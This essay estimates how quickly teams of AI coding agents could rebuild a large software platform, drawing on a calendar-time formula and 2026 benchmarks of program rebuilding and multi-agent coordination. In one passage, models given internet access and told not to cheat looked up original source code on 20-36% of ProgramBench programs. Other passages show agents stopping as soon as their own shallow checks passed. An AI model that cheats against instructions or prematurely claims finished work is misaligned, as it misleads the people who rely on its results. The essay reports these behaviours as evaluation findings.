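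A hierarchy can limit coordination, but only if workers under different managers rarely depend on each other's decisions. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) borrows Brooks's idea of a "surgical team", in which one mind makes the main design decisions and others support it, and restricts which agents talk to which. If every ten agents report to a manager and every ten managers to another, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four layers. Without a hierarchy, there would be about 50 million pairs of workers that might need to communicate. When workers under different managers do depend on each other's decisions, a question has to travel up the layers and back down, and the agents waiting for an answer either stop or guess.

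Tests can catch many wrong guesses, and thousands of agents can look for faults at once. Fixing faults in a complete system is harder to do in parallel. A fault that makes a program fail at startup may hide a second fault until the first is fixed, and METR gives this sort of debugging as its typical example of a long task that people can't split.

### A formula for calendar time

We can put these considerations into one formula:

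*T* = *S*/*s* + (*W* − *S*)/(*N* × *s* × *e*)

*T* is the calendar time and *W* is the total work in engineer-years. *S* is the serial work, the part of *W* that must be done one step at a time. *N* is the number of agents. The speed *s* is how many engineer-years of work one agent does in a calendar year, including nights and weekends. An agent that worked nonstop at an engineer's hourly pace would have an *s* of about 4.4. The efficiency *e* is the share of the agents' effort that becomes useful work instead of going to communication, duplication and repairs.

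The first part of the formula is the time for the serial work, which extra agents can't shorten, and the second is the time for everything else, which they can. With *s* and *e* both equal to 1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, a standard result about computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents. If 1% of the work is serial, no number of agents can finish more than 100 times faster than one agent.

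If 10,000 agents with a speed of 10 and an efficiency of 0.5 rebuild a platform of 10,000 engineer-years, the parallel part takes 10,000/(10,000 × 10 × 0.5) = 0.2 years, or 73 days, before any serial work. The table gives the calendar time in days for different numbers of agents and amounts of serial work, with serial work measured in the time one engineer would need.

| Number of agents | 30 days of serial work | 6 months of serial work | 2 years of serial work |
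|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 733 | 748 | 803 |
| 10,000 | 76 | 91 | 146 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 26 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 19 | 74 |

With two years of serial work, going from 100,000 agents to a million saves only six days. Even with 30 days of serial work, a million agents need almost four days. If agents work 10 times as fast as people, a three-day build must have less than 30 human days of serial work, counting weekends, because 30 days of serial work would fill all three days by itself. With 15 human days of serial work, finishing in three days would still take about 490,000 agents.

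A copy would be quicker. If it took the 100 to 900 engineer-years that the gotree ratio implies, 10,000 agents with the same speed and efficiency would finish the parallel part in 17 hours to a week. The length of the serial work would then determine whether the project took days or months.

The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that agents speed up every serial step, but a test that has to run for a week takes a week, and people make decisions at human speed. If a build has to stop for three days of human decisions, it can't be finished in three days, whatever *s* is. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats serial human thinking as the main limit on any new task, which is a reason to expect copying to go faster than inventing. The formula also treats *e* as fixed, but it probably falls as *N* grows. In the earlier illustration, where each colleague took up 1% of a person's time, efficiency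 was 0.91 for ten people, 0.51 for fifty and 0.01 for a hundred. An efficiency of 0.5 with 10,000 agents assumes that each agent can ignore nearly all the others.

An organisation that can't finish one project any sooner can still use extra agents to run more projects at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes this point with Gustafson's law, which, unlike Amdahl's, considers how much more work extra processors can do in a fixed time. A company whose platform needs two years of serial work would gain little from putting a million agents on it, but could build ten platforms in roughly the time it takes to build one.

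Timed runs by single agents give *s*. Epoch AI's figures for the gotree rebuild imply a speed of between 24 and 204, much higher than the 10 in the example, but the agent had a reference program to check its work against. With a speed of 100, the 73 days would become about a week. Comparisons between one agent and several give *e* for small programs. Lyu and colleagues found that runs with subagents cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much and produced only slightly better programs, which suggests an efficiency of around 0.3. Large systems built by groups of agents can show whether *e* falls when *N* reaches the hundreds or thousands.

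Nobody can observe *S* directly, but a finished project puts an upper limit on it, because the serial work must have fitted into the calendar time. The translation of Bun took less than 14 days, so if the agents worked at 10 times human speed, it contained at most about 140 human days of serial work. That limit applies only to translation, since the design was already settled.

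## The largest programs one agent can rebuild alone

The more code one agent can build alone, the fewer parts a platform has to be divided into. A platform of 30 million lines breaks into 600 parts if an agent can reliably produce 50,000 working lines, but 6,000 if it can manage only 5,000. With more parts to join, there are many more places where two agents can misunderstand each other. In 2026, several groups tested how much one agent can build by giving it a whole program to rebuild.

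### MirrorCode

The 25 programs that Epoch AI and METR chose for MirrorCode include Unix utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and file compression. An agent can run the original program on any input, but it can't read the original's code or use the internet. It also gets the documentation and some of the tests, which it can run as often as it wants. Epoch AI grades the finished program on hundreds to thousands of tests, about a third of them hidden. To solve the task, the agent's program must print exactly what the original prints in every test, including error messages.

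To prevent cheating, Epoch AI grades the code on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program. Otherwise, an agent could write a short program that calls the original and passes on its answers. Epoch AI also ran trials in which it told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded.

The best-known result is the 14-hour rebuild of gotree by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which cost $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command that edits dates. Under its own rule, Epoch AI can't count that as solved, though it considers the result near-perfect. The result was repeatable, according to the MirrorCode paper as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 each time. They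 probably managed a job far longer than the best public model's 12-hour time horizon in early 2026 because an agent copying gotree can check its answers at every step.

Agents also rebuilt larger programs. Opus 4.7 succeeded with pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. An early round of runs with a limit of a billion tokens (about $550) had failed to rebuild it. Across all the models and runs in the paper, agents perfectly rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs at least once and passed more than 99% of the tests on another four.

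Agents did worst on ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a tool that authenticates email. Ruff is probably hard because it applies many separate rules to whatever code it receives, and each rule is another chance to differ from the original. Line counts don't explain the results. One of the other programs, qsv_select, picks out and reorders the columns of a data table but has 87,000 lines, presumably because the count includes a lot of shared code that the job barely uses.

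The figure of 17 out of 25 counts a program as solved if any model succeeded once, so a single attempt by a particular model does less well. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Opus 4.7 first with a solve rate of 56%. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard with 64%. The two rates may not be comparable, since Epoch AI says the leaderboard, which drops the small programs, isn't directly comparable with the scores in the paper. On the leaderboard, agents write 15 medium and large programs in two programming languages each, with three attempts at each version and up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Companies have released stronger models since August, so 64% is probably too low for the end of the year. According to the paper, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could handle only simpler programs, such as a calendar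 utility.

One run on a very large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human help. Epoch AI believes that the most complex MirrorCode programs would take an engineer months. If this one would take three to six months, the agent was only 5 to 10 times as fast as a person in calendar time, compared with 24 to 204 times for gotree, and that assumes the run ended in a perfect program. One run is weak evidence, but if the advantage does shrink as programs grow, it would be smallest on the large programs where a platform rebuild needs it most. Nineteen days is also too long to count as "days", so rebuilding the largest programs that quickly would require dividing the work. In June, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that every model still failed on the most complex tasks, and in the results that Clark quotes, four programs had no run that passed 99%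 of the tests.

### Nine models and no complete rebuilds

ProgramBench, which appeared a few weeks before the full MirrorCode results, was much less encouraging. In May 2026 Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested nine models on 200 open-source programs ranging from 212 lines to 2.7 million, including the audio and video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. No model fully rebuilt any of them. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200. The models mostly had trouble with the same programs. They scored better on small command-line tools such as the search tool fzf, and none came close on FFmpeg or PHP.

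The task sounds almost identical to MirrorCode, with an original to run, documentation to read and no source code. The conditions were quite different.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limits on each attempt | 10 billion tokens and 7 days (leaderboard) | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| What Opus 4.7 cost | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
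| Share of attempts in which Opus 4.7 passed every test | 56% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 was used in both tests, so the gap doesn't come from a difference between models. The gotree rebuild cost 66 times as much as an average ProgramBench attempt, which could explain the gap, but the ProgramBench agents rarely ran out of time or steps. In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent submitted its program voluntarily. Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 model calls, with most of its allowance unused.

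The agent in ProgramBench probably stopped because nothing showed it that the program was wrong. In MirrorCode, an agent that thinks it has finished can run the visible tests and learn, for example, that 40 of them still fail. In ProgramBench, it would have to make up its own inputs, run the original and the copy on each, and compare the results. The agents had everything they needed to do this, but Opus 4.7 spent 23% of its actions running or inspecting the original and 49% writing code. MirrorCode's visible tests also show what kinds of input matter, which gives the agent a better idea of where to look.

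This difference would also apply to rebuilding a platform. A company with a large test suite can give its agents conditions similar to MirrorCode's. Without one, it would be wise to have agents write tests from the running system first, then keep them working until the copy passes, because an agent's own judgment that it has finished is evidently unreliable.

Program size only partly explains which programs agents can rebuild. Agents unsurprisingly failed to rebuild FFmpeg, which has nearly half a million lines and is far larger than anything they rebuilt in MirrorCode. But the median ProgramBench program has about half as many lines as gotree, which agents did rebuild, and they failed on even the smallest ProgramBench programs.

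Both benchmarks require a perfect score to pass, but this is harder to achieve in ProgramBench, where the median program has 770 tests, all of them hidden. An AI agent wrote those tests with access to the source code and instructions to exercise as much of it as possible, so they cover behavior that an ordinary user might never encounter. Yang, Lieret and colleagues checked that no test uses an option missing from the documentation, so an agent could have discovered everything by running the original program, if it had thought to try it.

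The way the models wrote their programs may also have hurt them. Opus 4.7 typically produced two-thirds of its final code in a single step, and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 never went back to change an existing file in about 40% of its runs. Among the attempts that passed at least three-quarters of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the human originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Some of the difference in length must come from missing features, since these programs could still fail up to a quarter of the tests. The small number of files matters more for a platform. It suits one agent rebuilding a small tool, but in a system with hundreds of contributors, agents working in parallel need separate files and later agents need to find their way around the code.

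ProgramBench also does not measure speed or memory use, so a copy could run orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues note. That would matter little for a tool someone runs once a day, but a great deal for a platform that serves millions of people.

These results are from May 2026, and newer models would very likely do better. Each run also used a single agent and a deliberately simple scaffold, although Lyu and colleagues found that adding subagents improved programs only slightly.

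### What an all-tests rule measures

Suppose that a rebuilt program has a 99% chance of passing each test, and that the tests are independent. With 770 tests, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. If the chance per test rises to 99.9%, it would pass them all 46% of the time. When a program must pass every test to count, an agent's score hardly changes as it improves from poor to good, then rises sharply as it goes from very good to nearly perfect. Real tests aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can cause dozens of failures, but the general pattern still holds. An agent could therefore score zero on ProgramBench even if its programs mostly work.

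Zero2Repo has agents build software from a requirements document without seeing the tests. Yang, Shi and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and agent software once on each of 17 tasks, and 134 of the 306 runs succeeded. Of the 172 failed runs, 121 produced a program that the graders could test. Most of these were near misses, with 95 passing at least 90% of the hidden tests, 80 passing at least 95%, and 23 passing at least 99%. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex, failed two tasks. It passed 505 of 507 tests on one, a library for reading and writing the YAML data format, and 308 of 320 on the other, a navigation filter written in C that no combination solved.

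In 28 of the other 51 failures, the agent hit the two-hour limit, and in 19 it stopped without handing anything in. The remaining four ended because of a token limit or an interruption during testing. More checking can turn a near miss into a success, but it can't help an agent that never submits. These failures were concentrated among the weaker models, and none of the runs with GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ended this way.

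Whether a near miss is good enough depends on what the failed test covers. One failure in 388 might be an oddly formatted error message, or it might be a customer being charged twice. The all-tests rule counts either one as total failure, and a percentage score counts either one as a loss of about a quarter of a percent, so neither measures how useful the program would be. For a platform, it matters more how easily the fault can be repaired. If a test catches the fault, an agent can often fix it in minutes. If no test covers it, the fault stays until a user runs into it, and by then other agents may have built on top of it.

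Results also varied with the agent software. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in Codex but 12 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, while Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode but 11 in Claude Code. Some of this variation must be chance, because each combination had only one run per task. On a program for handling large files in version control, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Sol passed 30% of the tests in one run and 96% in the other. Trying a task several times and keeping the best result might therefore help a lot.

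The successful runs were also cheap. GPT-6 Astra in Codex averaged 15 minutes and less than $5 a task. Like the ProgramBench agents, it had no access to tests, yet it solved most of the tasks. It probably helped that the models are newer, that the programs are mostly libraries and small tools, and that the unusually detailed specifications cover boundary cases and errors that an agent in ProgramBench has to find by experiment. A sufficiently detailed description may therefore partly replace visible tests.

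### Changes to large existing systems

Starting with an empty folder is easier in one respect, because there is no existing code to break. Agents building a platform would also start that way, but after the first few days most of them would be adding to a large body of code that other agents had written. Benchmarks built on large existing systems test this situation more directly, and the two most relevant ones gave almost opposite results.

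*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 proposals for major changes to 29 open-source systems. Large projects such as Python and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, discuss such changes in written proposals before anyone starts coding. One proposal called for replacing Python's parser, which works out the structure of a program. The proposals average 5,000 words, and the systems average 2.4 million lines of code. The human developers' versions of the changes average about 5,500 lines across 65 files. An agent gets the proposal and the code as it stood before the change, and has six hours. To succeed, it must pass tests of the new behaviour without breaking existing behaviour.

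Of 28 combinations of model and agent software, the best two each succeeded on 14% of the proposals. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which averaged 58 minutes and $15 per task in Claude Code, and three hours and $44 in simpler agent software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on at most 5%.

The failures were partial. Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 53% of the tests of new behaviour and finished 26% of the sections into which the researchers had divided the proposals. It also passed only 73% of the tests that the system had passed before the change. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent broke a quarter of the system, because a single error that stops the code from compiling can make every test fail at once.

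Agents failed mainly because they didn't find all the places in the code that needed changing. To test how much this mattered, Peng and colleagues gave three of the agents a list of the files involved and a description of the functions to provide, both taken from the human developers' solution. Their success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, to a maximum of 34%.

Agents were at least 2.4 times as likely to succeed when given a plan that named the right files and interfaces. This gives some support to the idea that manager agents could divide a platform among thousands of workers. But the plan in this experiment came from the finished solution, and a manager agent would have to write one beforehand. Even with the plan, two-thirds of the attempts failed.

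Snowflake, a cloud data company, reports far better results on its own code. Its SnowPR benchmark consists of 65 changes its engineers had made, nearly all to a single repository of 43 million lines, mostly Java and C++. Agents had three tries at each task, and the most successful one, Opus 5 in an internal version of Snowflake's coding agent, solved 62 at least once. The environment is about as close to a real platform as any public benchmark gets. In 39 of the tasks, the tests start their own copy of the database that holds Snowflake's internal records.

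Opus 5 has the top score on both benchmarks, so the difference in scores must come from the tasks or the scoring. A SnowPR change averages 262 lines in 4 files, about a twentieth the length of the average Lolbench change. An agent is much less likely to miss a file when it has to find 4 than when it has to find 65.

The task descriptions also differ. Snowflake checked automatically that each description names every new class or method the hidden tests use, so the agent knows what to call things and roughly what parts to build. Lolbench's proposals name only 7% of the classes involved, and working out the rest is much of the task. Snowflake also filtered its candidates heavily. Its largest search started with 13,965 changes from a single month, and simple rules left 4,218. An AI judge then rejected any change whose tests demanded more than a description could specify. AI agents inspected 384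 of the top-ranked changes and passed 84, and people reviewed every task built from these. This filtering makes the benchmark fairer, but it removes the vaguely specified work that takes up a good part of most engineers' weeks.

Allowing three attempts also raises the score. If the attempts are independent, an agent with only about a 64% chance of success on each one could solve 62 of 65 tasks. A company that wanted the same benefit on new work would need its own way to tell successful attempts from failed ones, because the hidden tests come from changes that engineers had already completed.

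Agents passed 80% of their attempts on Java changes but 55% on changes that spanned Java and C++. Snowflake describes only two of the 65 tasks as changing both languages, so the lower pass rate may reflect those two tasks as much as the languages. It is still quite plausible that crossing a boundary between two parts of a system makes work hard for agents.

These results suggest that agents can already make most small, clearly described changes to a very large system, but fail at most large changes that leave the details open. That boundary is moving, and both benchmarks used models that companies have since replaced. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has scores for newer models. Cognition had maintainers of open-source projects write criteria for whether they would accept a change, covering its design as well as its correctness. A change that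 fails an essential criterion gets zero, and others get a weighted score. In October, Opus 5.5 averaged 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

Cognition's previous version had smaller tasks and less demanding criteria. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5%. On the new version, in which the model solutions change 89% more lines, Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower and Gemini 4 Argon 21 points lower. Cognition changed several things at once, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of size alone. Much like Peng and colleagues, Cognition says the remaining difficulty is that models have trouble working out what the user wants when the instructions don't say, and don't foresee the long-term effects of their changes.

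### Whether the models remember the code

Almost all the programs in the rebuilding benchmarks are open source, and AI companies train their models on vast amounts of public code. Opus 4.7 may have relied more on recalling gotree's source code than on working out how the program behaves. If so, the results would be weak evidence about whether a model could rebuild a company's private platform, whose code no model has been trained on.

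Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorised their code. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed on some that did. If memorisation explained most of the successes, agents should have succeeded mainly on the programs that showed signs of it. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them.

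The choice of programming language is another check on whether models are reciting code from memory. On the leaderboard, agents write most of the programs once in Go, a popular language, and once in Ada, which has far less public code to learn from. A model can't copy a Go program into Ada word for word. Fable 5 averaged 64%, so even if it succeeded on every attempt in a popular language, it must also have succeeded on about 28% of the others. A model might still remember how a program is organised and translate that, so the Ada runs are stronger evidence against recitation than against remembering the design.

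Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried something similar in ProgramBench by forbidding agents to use the original program's language. The scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 fell noticeably, as expected if they had relied partly on memory. But all three of OpenAI's models improved by 4.2%, and the other four hardly changed. The rule raised Python's share of attempts from 36% to 51%, and the researchers suspect that some models had before been choosing languages that didn't suit them. It is therefore hard to tell from this experiment how much the agents relied on memory.

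Another of their experiments gives better evidence about whether the models had memorized the programs. They gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges concluded that the three stronger models had cheated on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are rough. Still, the cheating suggests that the models had not memorized those programs, since a model that could recite a program would have little reason to look it up.

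The Zero2Repo results are stronger evidence that familiarity helps. Across all 18 combinations, agents succeeded on 100 of 198 attempts at the 11 famous projects (51%) and 34 of 108 attempts at the six more obscure ones (31%). But the obscure projects may simply be harder, and they include the navigation filter that no agent solved. The gap is also smaller for the two best combinations, which succeeded on 20 of 22 attempts at the famous projects (91%) and 9 of 12 at the obscure ones (75%).

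Snowflake's benchmark avoids this problem because its code is private and has never been in public training data. Opus 5's success there shows that agents can work effectively in an enormous system they have not seen before, at least on changes of a few hundred lines. Nobody has published a comparable test in which an agent rebuilds a whole private program of gotree's size. The best guess for now is that MirrorCode scores somewhat overstate how well agents would do on unfamiliar software, perhaps by the 10 to 20 percentage points that separate the famous and obscure tasks in Zero2Repo. A company copying a platform would not need to rebuild much of the familiar software, because it can install an open-source database or web server for free. Its agents would spend their time on the parts that are not in any model's training data.

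## What parallel agents add over a single agent

If no single agent can rebuild a platform in days, the time a team of agents saves depends on the team's efficiency, *e* in the formula for calendar time. In 2026, several groups measured this efficiency by giving the same task to one agent and to a team.

### One agent against a main agent with subagents

Lyu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using OpenAI's Codex. They tested a single agent working alone against a main agent that could run up to 20 subagents at once and decided how many to start and what to give them. A run ended when the agent declared the task finished, or after four hours. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench.

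A team of agents might finish sooner without scoring higher, or score higher only because it spent more. Lyu and colleagues therefore saved the code every five minutes and ran the hidden tests on each copy, so they could compare scores at equal time and at equal cost. The table gives the averages for finished runs. All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so for the two newer models they reflect relative token use, not actual bills.

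| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, alone | Tests passed, with subagents | Minutes, alone | Minutes, with subagents | Cost, alone | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 27 | 19 | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 39 | 40 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 18 | 24 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 61 | 52 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

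Subagents raised the score by 1 to 5 percentage points at roughly three times the cost, a small gain compared with the random variation between runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks subagents helped in one repetition and hurt in the other. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one program, on which it passed 13% of the tests alone and 88% with subagents. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. After spending $3 on a ProgramBench task, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 76% of the tests alone and 1% with subagents.

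Subagents clearly saved time only on NL2Repo. After five minutes, teams passed 47% of its tests and single agents passed 17%. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so a module can pass as soon as one subagent has written it. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent writes the file that connects the modules. The main agents in teams got to that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for single agents. A platform falls between the two, since engineers can test each service separately but customers need them all to work together.

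Other groups found that teams often take longer than a single agent. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, ran their own team software on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, with four or five workers under a lead, scored higher than a single agent but cost 3 to 7 times as much. They took about 3.5 times as long when the lead waited for each worker. When the lead kept working, they took only 1.4 times as long, but the score dropped by about 6 points because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did. Telling the lead to collect every report first restored the score but raised the time to 3.1 times that of a single agent.

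*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with subagents switched on and off. On four of its five benchmarks, runs with subagents took longer in 11 of 12 comparisons and were 12 seconds quicker in the other. One Kimi Code run, which had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, shows how parallel work can waste time. At 17.5 minutes the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 subagents, then waited for all of them to return. Only two had reported back when time ran out. Five others had written unchecked code, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

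### Why subagents help on hard tasks

The gains on ProgramBench were larger on hard tasks. On 16 hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that subagents added an average of 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. One of these tasks is to rebuild atlas, a tool for managing database structure. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of its tests alone and 77% with subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points. Lyu and colleagues found evidence that teams gain from checking more, starting with a fresh conversation and writing more modular code. A single agent can do each of these to some extent.

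In all 17 single-agent runs by GPT-5.6 Sol that Lyu and colleagues read, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On skeema, another database tool, those checks never connected to a database. Subagents ran more comparisons with the original program. But a one-sentence instruction telling a single agent to try out the original's whole interface before writing any code recovered 6.7 of the 8.8 points, and raised the cost by 50% instead of 275%. The instruction did not help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked for over an hour before stopping.

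If a team gains by checking, more agents should help only while there is something left to discover. Samway and colleagues tested this by pairing a GPT-5.6 Sol lead with 2 to 16 workers that used Luna, a much cheaper model. Adding workers that explored the original program kept raising the score up to 16 workers, but adding workers that wrote code or tested the result didn't help beyond four. A team with 16 Luna explorers scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. On Commit0, however, a benchmark that supplies the file layout and the tests, workers helped most when they wrote code. A company translating its own platform is in a similar position, so it could probably use many more code-writing agents than an outsider who has to discover how the platform behaves.

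Good tests can also remove the advantage of a team. Lyu and colleagues gave the agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests for a library that parses database queries. On the remaining 368 tests, the single agent scored 86.7% and two teams scored 86.1% and 87.0%. Without the visible tests, single agents had averaged 71.5% and teams 82.0%.

**A fresh conversation.** A single agent's conversation grows as it works, and late in a long run the agent tends to keep making small edits to the same code. In all six comparisons that Lyu and colleagues made, agents with an empty conversation started faster. In one, GPT-6.1 Sol rebuilt delta, a program that displays the differences between files. After $153 of spending, the agent that kept its conversation passed 82.5% of the tests, a team passed 90.1%, and two agents that restarted with an empty conversation every three hours passed 89.3% and 91.7%. Every new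 subagent starts with an empty conversation, but restarts give the same benefit without parallel work, so this is not a reason to run a thousand agents at once.

**Modular code.** Working alone on delta for 20 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol put all 7,728 lines in one file. A team of agents wrote 22 files and passed 84% of the tests, compared with 75% for the single agent at equal cost. Some of this came from instructions, because Lyu and colleagues had told the team to split the work by module. A single agent given the same instructions recovered at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours. The evidence is limited, since only delta shows a clear benefit of this kind. Newer single agents also divide their code more without being told to. In these long runs, the median single-agent program had one file with GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

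### Long runs save more time, and break more code

Most runs in these comparisons lasted less than an hour, which leaves little chance to make up the time lost to dividing the work. Teams did better in longer runs. In eight pairs of runs on four programs, Lyu and colleagues gave a Claude Code team using Opus 5.5 two hours and a single agent four. After two hours, the team led in seven pairs and tied in the eighth. After four hours, the single agent had caught up to within a point of the team's two-hour score on average. The team cost about 1.8 times as much as the single agent over the first two hours. If the single agent spent at a steady rate, the team reached about the same score in half the time for about the same money.

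GPT-6.1 Sol teams, told to use up to 20 subagents aggressively, spent as much in four hours as single agents did in 20 to 47. At equal cost, the teams scored 10.3 points higher than single agents on delta and 1.4 higher on lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets, but 6.7 lower on solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language. The teams took five to twelve times less calendar time for the same spending, but the speedup to a given score may be smaller, because single agents improve slowly late in a run and may have come close to their final scores much earlier.

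Teams also broke their code more often. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 long single-agent runs. On solar, the main agent of a GPT-5.6 Sol team added a check that rejected any program with a line break after quoted text, which every import line has. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and didn't find the error. On Lua, a programming language, the main agent wrote the core of the interpreter and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. That gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed.

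A platform has far more such connections than an interpreter with nine libraries. Each connection needs an owner, and a manager agent that lists only the parts to build will leave some connections without one.

### How to divide the work

How a team divides the code has a large effect on its speed. *When Parallelism Pays Off* treats the division as a calculation. Each file takes some time to write, and each pair of files that share functions or data carries a communication cost if different agents write them. The best plan *P* minimises

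*T*(*P*) = *W*(*P*) + α × *C*(*P*)

where *W* is the longest chain of work that must happen in order, *C* is the total communication cost between agents, and α sets how much communication counts against time. If one agent writes everything, *C* is zero and *W* is the whole job. If every file has its own agent, *W* is as short as the dependencies allow and *C* is at its largest.

A system called Co-Coder divides a project among agents according to how its files depend on each other. It first asks a language model to outline the files and what each one imports. Files that almost everything depends on, such as shared constants, each get their own agent, and one agent takes all the top-level files that tie the program together. Co-Coder then groups the remaining files by how much they share, and lets an agent start a file as soon as the files it needs exist. On 18 projects averaging about 2,400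 lines, this was 2.1 times as fast as writing the files in sequence, cost 35% less and passed more tests. The savings probably come from each agent reading only its own part of the project. Simply handing out files to agents was 1.56 times as fast as sequential work but cost 60% more. Claude Code's own agent teams were the fastest, but they passed fewer tests than sequential work.

Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, tried to prevent conflicts before agents wrote any code. Each agent declared which parts of the code it would change, and a program called Claim Plane let two agents work at the same time only if their declarations did not overlap. Nikolaev tested this on 30 pairs of features in three Python projects, with three runs per pair. Both features worked in 23% of runs when the agents worked in parallel without any control, and in 50% when they worked in sequence. Claim Plane also reached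 50%, but by putting 97% of the runs in sequence. Among the 15 pairs that the benchmark labelled as conflicting, both features worked in 7% of parallel runs and 60% of sequential ones. For the other 15 pairs, the rate was 40% for both parallel and sequential runs.

Parallel work therefore did no harm when the features were independent, but Claim Plane could seldom identify which ones were. A looser version let agents start sooner and stopped them if they tried to change code they had not declared. It stopped 46 of 90 runs, and in 45 of these the agent had named the right file but not the part it tried to change.

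The model calls ran one after another, so Nikolaev estimated from logs that a parallel pair would take 134 seconds and a sequential pair 181. If agents retried failed pairs until one worked, with the same chance of success each time, each success would take nearly ten minutes in parallel and about six in sequence. The agents used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and agents using stronger models might conflict less.

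*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of organising agents to build ten web applications from written requirements. In the "pipeline" mode, an architect, programmers and a tester worked almost entirely in sequence. In the "swarming" mode, the freest form of parallel work, agents picked up tasks as they liked. Swarming was faster than the pipeline with only one of the three models. With DeepSeek v4 Pro, it took 76 minutes and the pipeline 111, with almost equal scores. With DeepSeek v4 Flash and GLM-5.2, it was slightly slower and scored lower.

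DeepSeek v4 Pro's average score also ranged from 69 to 87 out of 100 depending on the mode, a wider range than subagents produced in Codex. The lowest score came from a mode in which agents reviewed one another's changes late, as many open-source projects do. Ren and colleagues also found that 11% of failures happened only because something the check depended on was broken. If login fails, for example, no test of the chat function can run, however good the chat code is. In one run, a single broken feature prevented 14 other checks from running.

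### Teams of 128 and 1,024 agents

All of these teams had a few dozen agents at most. The largest controlled test is *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which gave up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild very large programs. Agensh has no main agent. Each worker announces on a shared board what it will build, works on its own copy, compares the result with the original program, merges it into the common version and picks another job. It also posts what it has learned so that others don't repeat its experiments.

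Zhan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the five hardest programs in ProgramBench, including FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. One agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, eight passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. On pandoc, which converts documents between formats, one agent passed 33.9%, 128 passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%. Larger teams did better, but none came close to a working copy.

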